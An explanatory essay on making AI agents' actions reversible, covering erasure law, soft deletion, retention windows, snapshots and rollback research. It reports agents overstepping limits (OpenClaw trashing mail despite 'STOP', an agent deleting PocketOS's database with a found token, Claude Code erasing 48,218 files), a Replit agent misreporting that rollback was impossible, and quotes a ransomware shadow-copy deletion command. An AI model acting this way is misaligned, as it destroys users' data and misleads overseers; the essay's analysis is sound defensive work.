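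It is unclear how much room the right to erasure leaves for holding data instead of deleting it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, examined the question in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Thirty-two regulators took part, and 764 organizations answered their questions. Half of the responding regulators were concerned about how organizations erase personal data from backups. Many organizations left backups out when handling erasure requests and gave no reason, and some waited until a newer backup overwrote the old one.

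One organization used something close to quarantine. When a retention period ended, a tool gathered a person's data from all the organization's systems and moved them to a separate, anonymized system that employees could not reach. A month later the data were permanently erased. The board called this an interesting solution and listed a similar method among its best practices. It also acknowledged it may need to explain what "without undue delay" means for backups, so a company can't assume that a month is always acceptable.

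Hiding personal data does not satisfy a request to erase it. The European Data Protection Board criticized organizations that let people delete an account or an app, kept the account in their internal systems, and thought they had complied with an erasure request. An agent that answers such a request by moving a customer's record to a holding folder would make the same mistake if it stopped there. Restoring a backup can also undo a lawful erasure. The board accepts that changing a backup is sometimes inadvisable, but in those cases it wants the organization to keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores.

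Immediate deletion can break the law too. Article 17 exempts data that an organization needs to meet another legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. One national regulator told the board that in most of the complaints it handled, the organization could lawfully refuse to erase the data. Suppose a customer asks an online shop to erase everything it has on her, and the shop's agent deletes invoices that tax law requires the shop to keep. *L* now includes the shop's own breach of the law. The agent should instead erase her marketing profile and keep the invoices for as long as the tax rules require. If it can't tell which rule applies, it can hold the data briefly, out of the staff's reach, while a lawyer reviews the request. A short hold is easier to defend than deleting the data or quarantining it indefinitely.

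### Whether an undo option breeds carelessness

If things are easy to restore, people might take less care in the first place. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) make this argument about the developers of AI agents in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. Users dislike constant requests for confirmation, so a developer who knows that mistakes are easy to undo may let an agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. The developer gets a smoother product, and others have to deal with the extra mistakes. The argument borrows from research on whether drivers with seatbelts take more risks, where the size of the effect is still disputed. Bhatia and Neuman call their version a hypothesis and have not measured it.

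Zhao and colleagues repeated three of their ambiguous tasks with 13 older agents, but changed the tool's description to say that the action could be undone and added a second tool for restoring the record. Several agents that had previously held back acted more often. In one task, where the request clearly identified one record but its reference to another matched two, four agents' rates of acting rose by 21 to 44 percentage points. The experiment did not include the three newer models.

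It's sensible for an agent to act more often and ask fewer questions when a mistaken cancellation costs $5 to reverse instead of $500. But the agents rarely told the user about the doubt. In the task where the search displayed one reservation but counted two, 12 of the 13 agents acted in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who hears only that the flight is cancelled has little reason to check whose flight it was, and so is unlikely to undo a mistake. In the formula, the undo tool lowered *r*, but the agents' silence also lowered *q*.

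Telling the user takes one sentence, and developers can require it whenever an agent relies on being able to undo something. Bhatia and Neuman would go further and count every reversal against the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near misses. That would give developers a reason to prevent mistakes even when they are easy to fix. It could also give them a reason to make the undo button harder to find, so the record should probably include mistakes that users discover too late to reverse as well as those that were reversed.

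## Soft deletion and the retention window

Soft deletion gives people a limited time to undo a deletion. It helps only if someone notices the loss before the purge and nothing triggers the purge early, so its usefulness depends largely on how long the retention window is and who can shorten it.

Google's *Soft delete*, a set of rules for designers of programming interfaces, describes the usual steps. When a program requests a deletion, the service leaves the data in place, marks the item as deleted, and records when it was deleted and when the service is due to erase it. The item disappears from ordinary lists, but a program that requests it by name still receives it, labelled as deleted. Until the data are erased, a separate "undelete" request removes the mark. Google gives 30 days as an example of a reasonable wait.

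The service only changes a marker, so it can soft-delete a terabyte as quickly as a single page, but this frees no storage until the purge. The item also keeps its identifier, which causes trouble for scripts that delete an item and immediately create a replacement with the same identifier.

The trash folder on a desktop computer works similarly, but it often has no timer and keeps files until the user empties it.

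### Received email

Gmail has two retention windows. A deleted message stays in the trash for 30 days, during which its owner can restore it. After the message leaves the trash, an administrator of an organization's account can recover it for another 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. This second window doesn't cover drafts or messages deleted from the spam folder.

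Outlook, the mail program in Microsoft 365, also has a second stage of soft deletion. When ordinary users "permanently" delete a message, they can still recover it from a folder called Recoverable Items within 30 days, according to a help page from Oklahoma State University. Microsoft's security tools distinguish soft deletion, which the message's owner can reverse, from hard deletion, which the owner can't.

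In 2024, Microsoft listed soft deletion and quarantine among the steps that could follow an automated investigation of a malicious email, and both required a person's approval. It listed hard deletion only among the actions that security staff took manually. The same division makes sense for AI agents, at least for received mail.

An incident in February 2026 shows how much a trash folder can save. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her real inbox exceeded the amount of text the language model could take in at once, so OpenClaw replaced the older parts of the conversation with a summary that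 left out her instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) describes the screenshot that Yue posted, in which one of the agent's commands includes a comment about its plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from a list of messages to keep. Yue sent four messages in three minutes, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut the agent down there.

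A week later, the researcher Kate Crawford told a technology conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The agent itself reported only that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". If that is accurate, Yue could have recovered all of them, because Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days and archiving a message only removes it from the inbox.

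It is unclear how many messages Yue put back. Restoring the inbox exactly would also require a list of the messages the agent had moved. Without one, she would have to separate them from the messages she had trashed or archived herself.

The agent happened to use the trash, but it may have been able to delete messages permanently. Its commands ran through gog, a command-line program for Google services. A version released five weeks earlier, *gogcli* (2026), requested full access to Gmail by default, which includes permission to delete permanently. In a later version, *gog*, users have to grant that permission separately, and the instructions recommend the trash instead.

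Google offers a narrower permission that lets a program read, send and trash messages but not bypass the trash to delete them permanently. Another mail program, *gmcli*, never requests anything broader, so that "even a bug in this tool cannot destroy your mail irreversibly". This protection doesn't depend on the agent's instructions, because Google's servers would reject a permanent deletion even if a faulty summary had dropped every rule the user gave.

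### Versions and locks in cloud storage

A trash folder doesn't protect a file that someone overwrites, so some cloud storage services also keep old versions. In Amazon's S3, a customer can turn on versioning. If an agent then saves an empty document over a report, S3 keeps the full report as an older version. An ordinary delete request only places a marker on top of the stored versions, and removing the marker brings the file back. A program can permanently delete a version by naming it in a delete request, but S3 requires a separate permission for this.

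S3 can also lock a version until a set date. In the stricter of its two modes, nobody can delete the version before then, including the account owner. Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store passwords and encryption keys, has a similar option called *purge protection*. The vault keeps deleted keys for 7 to 90 days, and with purge protection on, nobody can permanently delete them sooner. Once it is on, nobody can turn it off, including Microsoft. This is strict, but losing an encryption key means losing everything encrypted with it.

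Locks work less well for personal data. If a customer has a right to have her record erased, a company that has locked the record for a year can't honor that right. A short lock, or one that covers only keys and system files, avoids most of this problem.

Other services differ widely. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that works the same way from the website, programming interface and command line, though users can also empty it immediately. According to Akamai's *Delete a volume*, deleting a volume, or virtual disk, "cannot be undone". A developer who moves an agent between providers can therefore lose the retention window even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

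### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where programmers test changes before releasing them to customers.

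The agent found that a login credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it gave access to the whole account. The volume held the live database, and the agent deleted it with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

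When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause, but a mistaken belief about the volume is consistent with the rest of the incident.

The backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had an account in the restored database.

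A customer who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard, the website for managing servers, would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway introduced this delay for whole projects in March 2025, after many users had begged it to restore projects they had deleted by mistake (Railway, 2025). *Restore Deleted Volumes* (Railway, 2025) announced the same delay for volumes in August. But a deletion request through the programming interface, or API, still took effect immediately. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that automated scripts had come to rely on the API carrying out each request immediately.

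Railway had a warning less than two weeks earlier. On 13 April, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong one of two database volumes through the API. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". People could make this mistake without an agent, but agents work mostly through APIs and command lines, where the safeguard was missing. Microsoft had a similar gap in 2023, when Defender deleted shortcuts without quarantining them first.

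Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Abdelwahab writes that deleting the volume had made its backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. It is unclear which copies Railway used. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The data existed throughout, but PocketOS could not access them when the rental businesses opened on Saturday. With a working undo button, Crane could probably have restored the database on Friday afternoon.

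Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane claims that all Railway tokens carried full permissions. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already create tokens limited to one project or one environment, but the process did not make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging might well have prevented the deletion. Still, customers can't be expected to choose a narrower permission if the page for creating tokens doesn't explain what the broad one allows.

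### Which deletions Railway now delays

Within days of the incident, Abdelwahab announced that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, described a narrower change, which applied to volumes deleted through the API.

On 18 June, a Railway customer using the company's command-line program to remove some empty duplicate projects also deleted a live one, which held data for Shopify merchants (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). Railway's support staff replied that deletions from the command line or the API "take effect immediately and permanently", and that only the dashboard offered the 48-hour window. The reply did not mention disaster backups, and the customer had not set up any backups. Support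 asked the storage team to check whether the data still physically existed, but the thread closed without a public answer.

The likeliest explanation is that the change in the spring covered requests to delete a volume but not requests to delete the project around it. The support staff may also have relied on outdated guidance, though they did find the volume already marked as deleted. In August, two other customers deleted volumes through the API and the command line, and Railway held both volumes for 48 hours. Together, the announcements and support threads suggest the following:

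| What the customer deletes | From the dashboard | From the API or command line |
|---|---|---|
| A volume | 48-hour window since August 2025 | Immediate until late April 2026, then a 48-hour window |
| A whole project | 48-hour window since March 2025 | Immediate in June 2026, according to support staff |

Anyone who gives an agent access to a service like this should test the undo feature first. It takes a few minutes to create a test project, delete it by each route the agent can use, and try to restore it. Before April, this would have exposed the gap in the API, and after April, the one in project deletion.

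The window also needs to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. Forty-eight hours is usually enough for a live database, because customers complain within minutes, but it is less suitable for an archive that somebody opens twice a year. Even for a database, a 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a small company with nobody working at the weekend could miss it.

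### Deletions that look like failures

Both August customers thought their deletions had failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon had moved a database to another region and wanted to remove the old volume. The command-line program reported the volume deleted and the API returned "true", but the volume still appeared in the list with the state "READY". meirelon tried again in several ways, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service. Railway then explained that the first deletion had worked and the volume was still in its 48-hour retention window.

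A week later, alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, listed six ways of trying to delete a volume that was already due for deletion, then asked Railway's staff to remove it by force. The same project contained a live database in a volume with a very similar name, and alfer-svg warned the staff not to touch it. An agent that escalates in this way might not be so careful, and each new attempt could delete the wrong thing.

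The confusion can also stop people from restoring an item. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a case from July in which a customer deleted a development database by mistake, then found its volume listed with a deletion date and the status "Ready". The customer attached the volume to a service and the program reported success, but the files remained inaccessible. Railway had frozen the volume, which could be recovered only through a link it had emailed to the workspace's administrators. The customer learned this too late and lost the data, which was only for testing.

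These people could all ask for help, but an agent usually has only the service's reply to rely on. meirelon suggested that the reply should read "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the confusion at the first attempt. Google's rules go further and recommend that the service return the deleted item, including its purge time, instead of an empty confirmation. They also recommend leaving the item out of ordinary lists, so that an agent checking the list would see that the deletion had worked.

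A useful reply to an agent might be: "Volume orders-db in the production environment is queued for deletion. An administrator can restore it until 18 August, 16:35 UTC. Its backups will remain until then. Repeating this request has no effect." The name of the environment matters because PocketOS's agent believed it was deleting something in staging. A reply containing the word "production" could have revealed the mistake in time to act. The agent can also pass the deadline on to the user, who may not otherwise know that the volume can be restored.

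A second request to delete the same item should also get a clear answer. Under Google's rules, it normally returns a "not found" error. This discourages further attempts, but an agent could conclude that it had the wrong name and look for a similar one. A message such as "Already deleted, purge due on 18 August" would be safer.

### Who should be able to purge

An agent that deletes the wrong item will often repeat the mistake when it empties the trash. If PocketOS's agent had soft-deleted the volume and then noticed it in a list, it would still have believed the volume was left over from staging. With permission to purge, it might have deleted the volume permanently. The identity that deletes should therefore not also have permission to purge. Since April 2026, Google's rules have required a separate permission for immediate permanent deletion. For bulk purges, Google also recommends that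 the service return only a sample of what it would delete, unless the request explicitly tells it to proceed.

Railway used a simpler method in August. When alfer-svg asked for the volume to be removed by force, the company replied that the window "cannot be shortened". This was annoying for a customer who wanted the volume gone, but meirelon's similarly sized volume cost only about two cents a month.

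An agent that can shorten the retention window to zero or delete backups has much the same power to destroy recoverable copies as one that can purge them. To prevent recovery, ransomware often deletes a computer's shadow copies before it encrypts the files. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* covers deleting both volumes and backups, so a token for the whole account would have let the agent request both. It also describes a way to lock a backup, but the lock is meant to prevent the backup from expiring.

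Where the backups are stored matters as much as who may delete them. According to Railway's *Backups*, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and customers can restore a backup only into the same project and environment. Someone who loses a whole project may therefore have nowhere to restore its backups. A nightly copy stored with another company, under a password the agent never sees, would protect against both problems. It would have spared PocketOS most of the damage, since Crane could have restored data that was a day old instead of three months old.

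It is less clear whether the agent should be able to restore what it deletes. If it can, it may fix its own mistake in seconds, but it could also do harm, for example by restoring a customer record that the company had a duty to erase. Railway leaves the decision to people by emailing the restoration link to administrators. This works only if somebody reads the email within 48 hours, and an agent that also tidies an administrator's inbox could archive the message before anyone sees it.

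For most files, it seems reasonable to let the agent restore items it deleted, as long as it records each restoration. Someone still has to be able to purge items early, because a leaked password list or a valid erasure request can't always wait 30 days. A company can reserve that power for an administrator, or for a separate program that purges only the items an administrator has listed and takes no instructions from the agent.

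## Snapshots and rollback

A retention window protects a spreadsheet that an agent deletes, but not one that it fills with wrong figures. Restoring a snapshot can undo both kinds of damage. Windows has been able to take disk snapshots since 2003, and security companies came to rely on them against ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key.

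### Rolling back ransomware

The Windows feature, Volume Shadow Copy, saves only what changes, because copying a whole disk every few hours would be slow and would soon fill another disk. It copies almost nothing when it takes the snapshot. Afterwards, before a program overwrites a 16-kilobyte block for the first time, Windows copies the block's old contents to a reserved area. To show the disk as it was at noon, Windows combines these saved blocks with those that haven't changed since. If users have overwritten two gigabytes since noon, the snapshot takes up about two gigabytes.

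The unchanged blocks exist only on the live disk, so this kind of snapshot is useless if the disk breaks. It helps against mistakes and attacks, but the owner still needs a backup somewhere else.

SentinelOne's security software uses shadow copies, which are snapshots made by Windows, to reverse ransomware damage. According to SentinelOne, an administrator can return files, registry entries and system settings to an earlier snapshot with one click. SonicWall's *Configuring Windows VSS for Rollback*, a guide to a product that includes SentinelOne's program, says that the program by default takes a snapshot every four hours and another when the computer starts or shuts down. The snapshots leave out mapped network shares, which are server folders that appear as extra drives on a computer. If ransomware on a laptop encrypts the accounting department's shared folder, rolling back the laptop will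 not restore that folder.

A snapshot also lacks any changes made after it was taken. If a lawyer finishes a contract at 1 p.m. and ransomware encrypts it at 3 p.m., a snapshot from noon can't restore the finished version. SentinelOne advertises that customers will not lose recent work, and claims that its program also saves copies before files change. SonicWall's guide describes only the periodic snapshots, so a careful customer would test SentinelOne's claim before relying on it.

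Disk space limits how long the snapshots last. SonicWall recommends setting aside 10 percent of the disk, and at least 5. With 1 percent, there may be room for only one snapshot, and the next one will overwrite it with the encrypted files. The administrator then has less than four hours to respond, or a few minutes if the attack comes just before the next snapshot is due.

Even 10 percent of the disk can be too little snapshot space for a large attack. On a 500-gigabyte disk, that is 50 gigabytes. If ransomware encrypts 200 gigabytes of files in place, Windows has to save up to 200 gigabytes of old blocks, and it discards snapshots when it runs out of room for them. Rollback therefore works best if the security program stops the attack early.

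Ransomware often deletes snapshots before it encrypts anything, because a victim who can restore the files has no reason to pay for the key. A program with administrator rights can delete them with one command, "vssadmin delete shadows /all". MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists this under technique T1490, "Inhibit System Recovery", along with related steps such as deleting backup catalogues and turning off Windows' repair features. SentinelOne names WannaCry and REvil as ransomware that disables recovery in this way.

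The command also has legitimate uses. SonicWall's guide gives it to administrators who want to remove snapshots. An AI agent trying to free disk space could find 50 gigabytes of shadow copies and run the same command. Its owner would not notice the loss until the next mistake, when there would be no snapshot to restore.

SentinelOne's program prevents other programs from deleting the snapshots. To turn this protection off, an administrator needs a passphrase specific to that computer, which SonicWall's customers download from a management console. Ordinary programs therefore cannot turn it off unless the passphrase is stored where they can read it. PocketOS's agent deleted a database using a token it had found in an unrelated file, so a company should not store the passphrase on a machine where an agent works. SentinelOne acknowledges that rollback cannot undo data theft, and many ransomware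 gangs now steal data before they encrypt it.

### Undoing a security response

Security staff and their tools also act on false alarms and need a way to reverse those actions. Microsoft lists nine kinds of Defender action that staff can undo after deciding that a device or file is not a threat: isolating a device, containing a device, containing a user, restricting which code can run, quarantining a file, removing a registry key, stopping a service, disabling a driver and removing a scheduled task. Staff can undo both manual and automatic actions from a history of completed actions.

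None of these actions needs a snapshot of the whole computer, because each has a known opposite. Defender releases an isolated device by lifting a network block, and it needs only a copy of a scheduled task to restore it. An isolated device also stays connected to Defender, so staff can release it remotely. The computers that McAfee's update disconnected from the network in 2010 had no such connection.

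Undoing an action doesn't restore what was lost in the meantime. If Defender removes a company's nightly backup task on Monday and staff put it back on Thursday, three nights of backups are missing. Restarting a stopped service also doesn't recover the data it held in memory.

This approach suits an AI agent whose tools each do one well-defined thing, such as adding a user to a mailing list or changing a server's size. The developer can write the opposite action for each tool and store the few values it needs. The approach suits a coding agent less well, because a coding agent can change any file in a project, often dozens at once, and can run programs that do almost anything.

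### Checkpoints in coding agents

Most makers of coding agents have chosen *checkpoints*, snapshots that the software takes automatically as the agent works. Anthropic added them to Claude Code in September 2025. Each message from the user starts a new checkpoint, and the user can later rewind the files, the conversation or both. Cursor saves a snapshot before its agent changes the code and keeps it on the user's computer, separate from the project's version history. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, saves the project's files to a hidden repository in the user's home folder before one of its editing tools changes a file. When Gemini CLI launched in 2025, this feature was off by default.

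Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes that the agent makes with its own editing tools. According to Anthropic's 2025 instructions, they do not cover files changed by shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to run other programs. An agent that deletes a file with "rm" therefore bypasses the checkpoints, just as it would bypass a quarantine.

Software can easily save a file's old text before an editing tool changes it, because the tool receives the file's name and the new text. Saving the right files before a shell command runs is harder, because the command may start a script that decides which files to change only once it is running. To be safe, the software would have to save everything the script might reach, which could be the whole disk.

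In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files this way. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the project was a program for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs, and the first 10 went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could make and test corrections without touching the working files.

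The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. These led to the working project. Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The script followed the junctions and deleted files in the working project too. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted. The developer believes the other 48,218 were live.

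The script took 103 seconds, or about 540 files a second, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. It had already finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because the agent had broken something. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the Reddit post is no longer available.

The developer used Git, which records earlier versions of a project. But Git keeps those versions in a folder named ".git" inside the project, and the script destroyed the file contents stored there. Git's index, a list of the project's files, survived, so Git could still display thousands of file names but could not restore the files. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. PocketOS had the same problem because Railway stored its backups in the volume that the agent deleted.

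SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers blamed the missing remote copy. That is partly fair, since one "git push" to another server that morning would have saved most of the work. But the developer had told the agent not to touch the working files, and had reason to trust it with the eleventh job after ten had succeeded. Some commenters suggested Volume Shadow Copy, which could have preserved the files if Windows had been taking snapshots of that drive. It is unclear whether the developer had any snapshots.

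Claude Code also has a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach. Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows unless the user installs WSL2, a Linux layer. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the mirror would probably have stopped this script at the first junction, before there was anything to roll back.

### The agent that ruled out a rollback

Even when a snapshot exists, an agent may not know about it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people program by describing what they want. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but by his account it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

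Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

The agent's mistake about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A user who believes the data are gone may rebuild them by hand or let the retention window run out. Claude made a similar mistake in November 2026 when it told William Baude that the deleted syllabus could not be restored. In both cases, the agent reported only what it could find from where it was working, but the copy was elsewhere.

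An agent can just as easily promise a restoration that then fails. Developers can avoid both errors by having the agent query the recovery system and report the result, including the time of the latest snapshot. If the agent can't access that system, it should tell the user so and suggest whom to ask.

### Saving the old state before each change

Two recent designs build recovery into the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, so recovery doesn't depend on the agent remembering to make a copy. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built mainly at Amazon, for running agents that work for hours or days. Before one of its file tools writes anything, L3M saves the file's old contents to Git's storage. At the end of each turn, it bundles that turn's saved files into one commit (a recorded version in Git) and records the position of the agent's branch (a separate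 line of work) in an undo journal.

To rewind to turn 12, L3M restores every file that the agent's tools have changed since then and moves the branch back. It keeps the later turns but hides them from the language model, and adds a note to the agent's log that the agent has returned to turn 12. Somebody investigating an accident can therefore still read what the agent did before the rewind.

L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that restoring a saved file gives back exactly the contents that the edit replaced. The theorem explicitly assumes that Git returns what it stored. In the formal model of an edit, the undo first compares the file with what the agent wrote and stops if they differ. The proof is stronger evidence than a few successful trials, but it covers only edits that pass through the journal.

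L3M avoids two of the problems in the 48,218-file incident. Its file tools do not follow symbolic links, the Linux equivalent of junctions. The agent also works in a checkout, a working copy of the files, while the journal and stored versions are kept elsewhere, so deleting the agent's whole working directory loses nothing that L3M has saved. The journal does not cover shell commands. Eisenach and colleagues classify the effects of these commands as impossible to undo, even in a sandbox, along with anything that has left the computer. Git also eventually deletes the saved contents when it clears out unneeded data.

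*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a similar step as the last of four defences for agents that attackers may have taken over. The first three try to block harmful tool calls. The fourth, called Chronicle, saves the contents and metadata of a file or configuration before the software overwrites or deletes it. Chronicle links each snapshot to the action that prompted it and the decision that allowed that action. The agent cannot alter the snapshots, and the user starts a recovery with the command "chronicle rollback".

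Fokou's aim is that no action within the system's own domain be "truly irreversible". But by default, Chronicle keeps only 100 snapshots, for up to 30 days. If each edit produced a snapshot, an agent that edits 20 files an hour would push out its first one after about five hours. At the speed of the script that deleted the 48,218 files, 100 separate snapshots would cover less than a fifth of a second.

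Chronicle can also save only what the software identifies before an action destroys it. A request to delete "report.docx" names the file, but if the request is to run "cleanup.ps1", the software would have to work out what the script will delete before starting it. Fokou tested Parallax with 280 simulated attacks and blocked 98.9 percent of them with the default settings. That result measures the checks that come before an action, so it is little evidence of how well Chronicle restores files after an attack gets through.

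### When somebody else has changed the file

A snapshot records the past, but people carry on working after it, so restoring a whole file can erase a colleague's later edit. Waghmare and Sufi compared this method with two others. They used four small text files, which differed in their characters and line endings, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Put back the whole file from the saved copy.
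- Put back the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- Merge three versions of the file: the one before the agent's edit, the one just after it and the current one. This *three-way merge* shows which changes came from the agent and which came later, so a program can remove the former and keep the latter.

Each method gave the same result with all four files:

| Later change | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
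|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work erased | Nothing changed, person must decide | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work erased | Nothing changed, person must decide | Nothing changed, person must decide |

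Restoring the whole file removed the agent's edit in all 12 cases, but in eight it also destroyed the colleague's work. The cautious second method never destroyed anything, but it recovered only the four files that nobody else had touched. The merge recovered eight files and left four for a person to sort out. In a fourth scenario, the software could not save a copy before the agent's edit, so it did not apply the edit.

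The merge seems like the best choice for text, but it only compares lines, so it can introduce errors. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a price from $10 to $12 at the top of a quotation, and a colleague then adds a total at the bottom based on $12. Because the two changes are in different paragraphs, the merge would restore the price, keep the total and report success, even though the total no longer matches the price. Somebody should check a merged file if its parts depend on each other.

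Waghmare and Sufi chose these scenarios to test particular claims, and their files were simple, so the fractions don't show how often a rollback loses work in a real office. The colleague's change always came between the agent's edit and the undo. But if somebody types during the rollback, a program could find the file unchanged and then overwrite a sentence that arrived a moment later.

### Git commits and database rows

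The same two researchers tested six tools that agents use to work with Git and the database program SQLite. They set up 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test data, and got the same results when they repeated everything from the start. In the simplest Git scenario, an agent made a commit and the researchers undid it with a "soft reset", the method they suggest in their catalogue of agent tools. This moved the branch back and restored everything they measured.

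The soft reset did not fully work when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps three files that record which branches it is combining. The reset restored the branch and the project's files but not these three. A programmer would find the right text in every file and might not realize that the record of the merge was gone. The next commit would record the combined work as if it had come from one branch.

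L3M also undoes commits by resetting a branch. Its proof assumes that a reset puts the branch back where it was, which was true in this scenario too. But the proof covers only the branch's position, not the other state Git stores, so it would not rule out losing the merge files.

In a third Git scenario, a colleague made a commit after the agent's. The experimenters then told Git to go back one commit, as someone might to undo the agent's latest step. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. "Undo the last change" is dangerous in any shared system because someone else may have made a newer change by the time the command runs. When the experimenters added a check that the agent's commit was still the latest, the undo stopped and the colleague's commit survived.

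In one SQLite case, an agent created a table by mistake, and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its earlier state but also erased the colleague's row. The rollback would have fully passed a test that compared only the database before the mistake and after the rollback.

SQLite's "ROLLBACK" command could not undo the changes made by another tool. A program can group changes into a transaction and cancel them with this command, but only until it commits them, which makes them permanent. The tool committed each change before it returned an answer to the agent, so when the experimenters issued the command, there was no open transaction to cancel. An agent that has learned from textbooks that databases support rollback could easily rely on it here by mistake.

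Saving the old value beforehand worked better. If an agent changes a customer's discount from 5 percent to 50, the undo can be "set this discount to 5 percent if it is still 50". In the experiments, this kind of update restored the right row and left colleagues' changes to other rows alone. If somebody had since corrected the same row, the condition no longer matched and the update did nothing. Each undo needs only one old value, so the method takes little storage when an agent edits records one at a time.

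### Drafts in a closed browser tab

Agents increasingly work through web browsers, where a misplaced click can close a tab with a half-written message in it. Waghmare and Sufi typed two short drafts into forms that stored text in different ways. They then closed the tab and tried to recover the drafts in Chromium (the open-source basis of Google's Chrome), Firefox and Safari. They tested 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and ran every case twice with the same results.

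| How the page stores the draft | Opening the address again, any browser | Reopening the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopening the closed tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Saved for the life of the tab | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Saved on the computer after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Only the first edit saved | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
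| Editor with formatting, no saving | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Safari ran as an ordinary desktop program, while the other two ran without a visible window, so the differences may not come entirely from the browsers. Still, closing a tab could be harmless or could lose the text for good, depending on how the website was built and how the experimenters tried to recover the text. An agent can't tell which will happen from the name of its tool; it would have to know whether the page saves drafts. Many webmail sites use editors with formatting, the kind that lost everything in this experiment, so closing the tab could lose a draft unless the site itself saves it.

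Restarting the browser did more damage. In Chromium and Firefox, drafts that the page had saved on the computer came back only if the browser restarted with the same profile, the folder where it keeps a user's data. Developers often give an agent a fresh, temporary profile for each task, which improves security by keeping the user's passwords away from the agent. But if the browser crashes, a draft may be lost unless the website has stored it on a server.

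### What a recovery test should measure

Waghmare and Sufi argue that a recovery test should check whether the agent's mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work is still there. After the agent makes its change, a tester can add a paragraph or a database row under a colleague's name, run the rollback, and look for both the mistake and the addition. Without the added row, the test would miss the most damaging result in their SQLite experiments.

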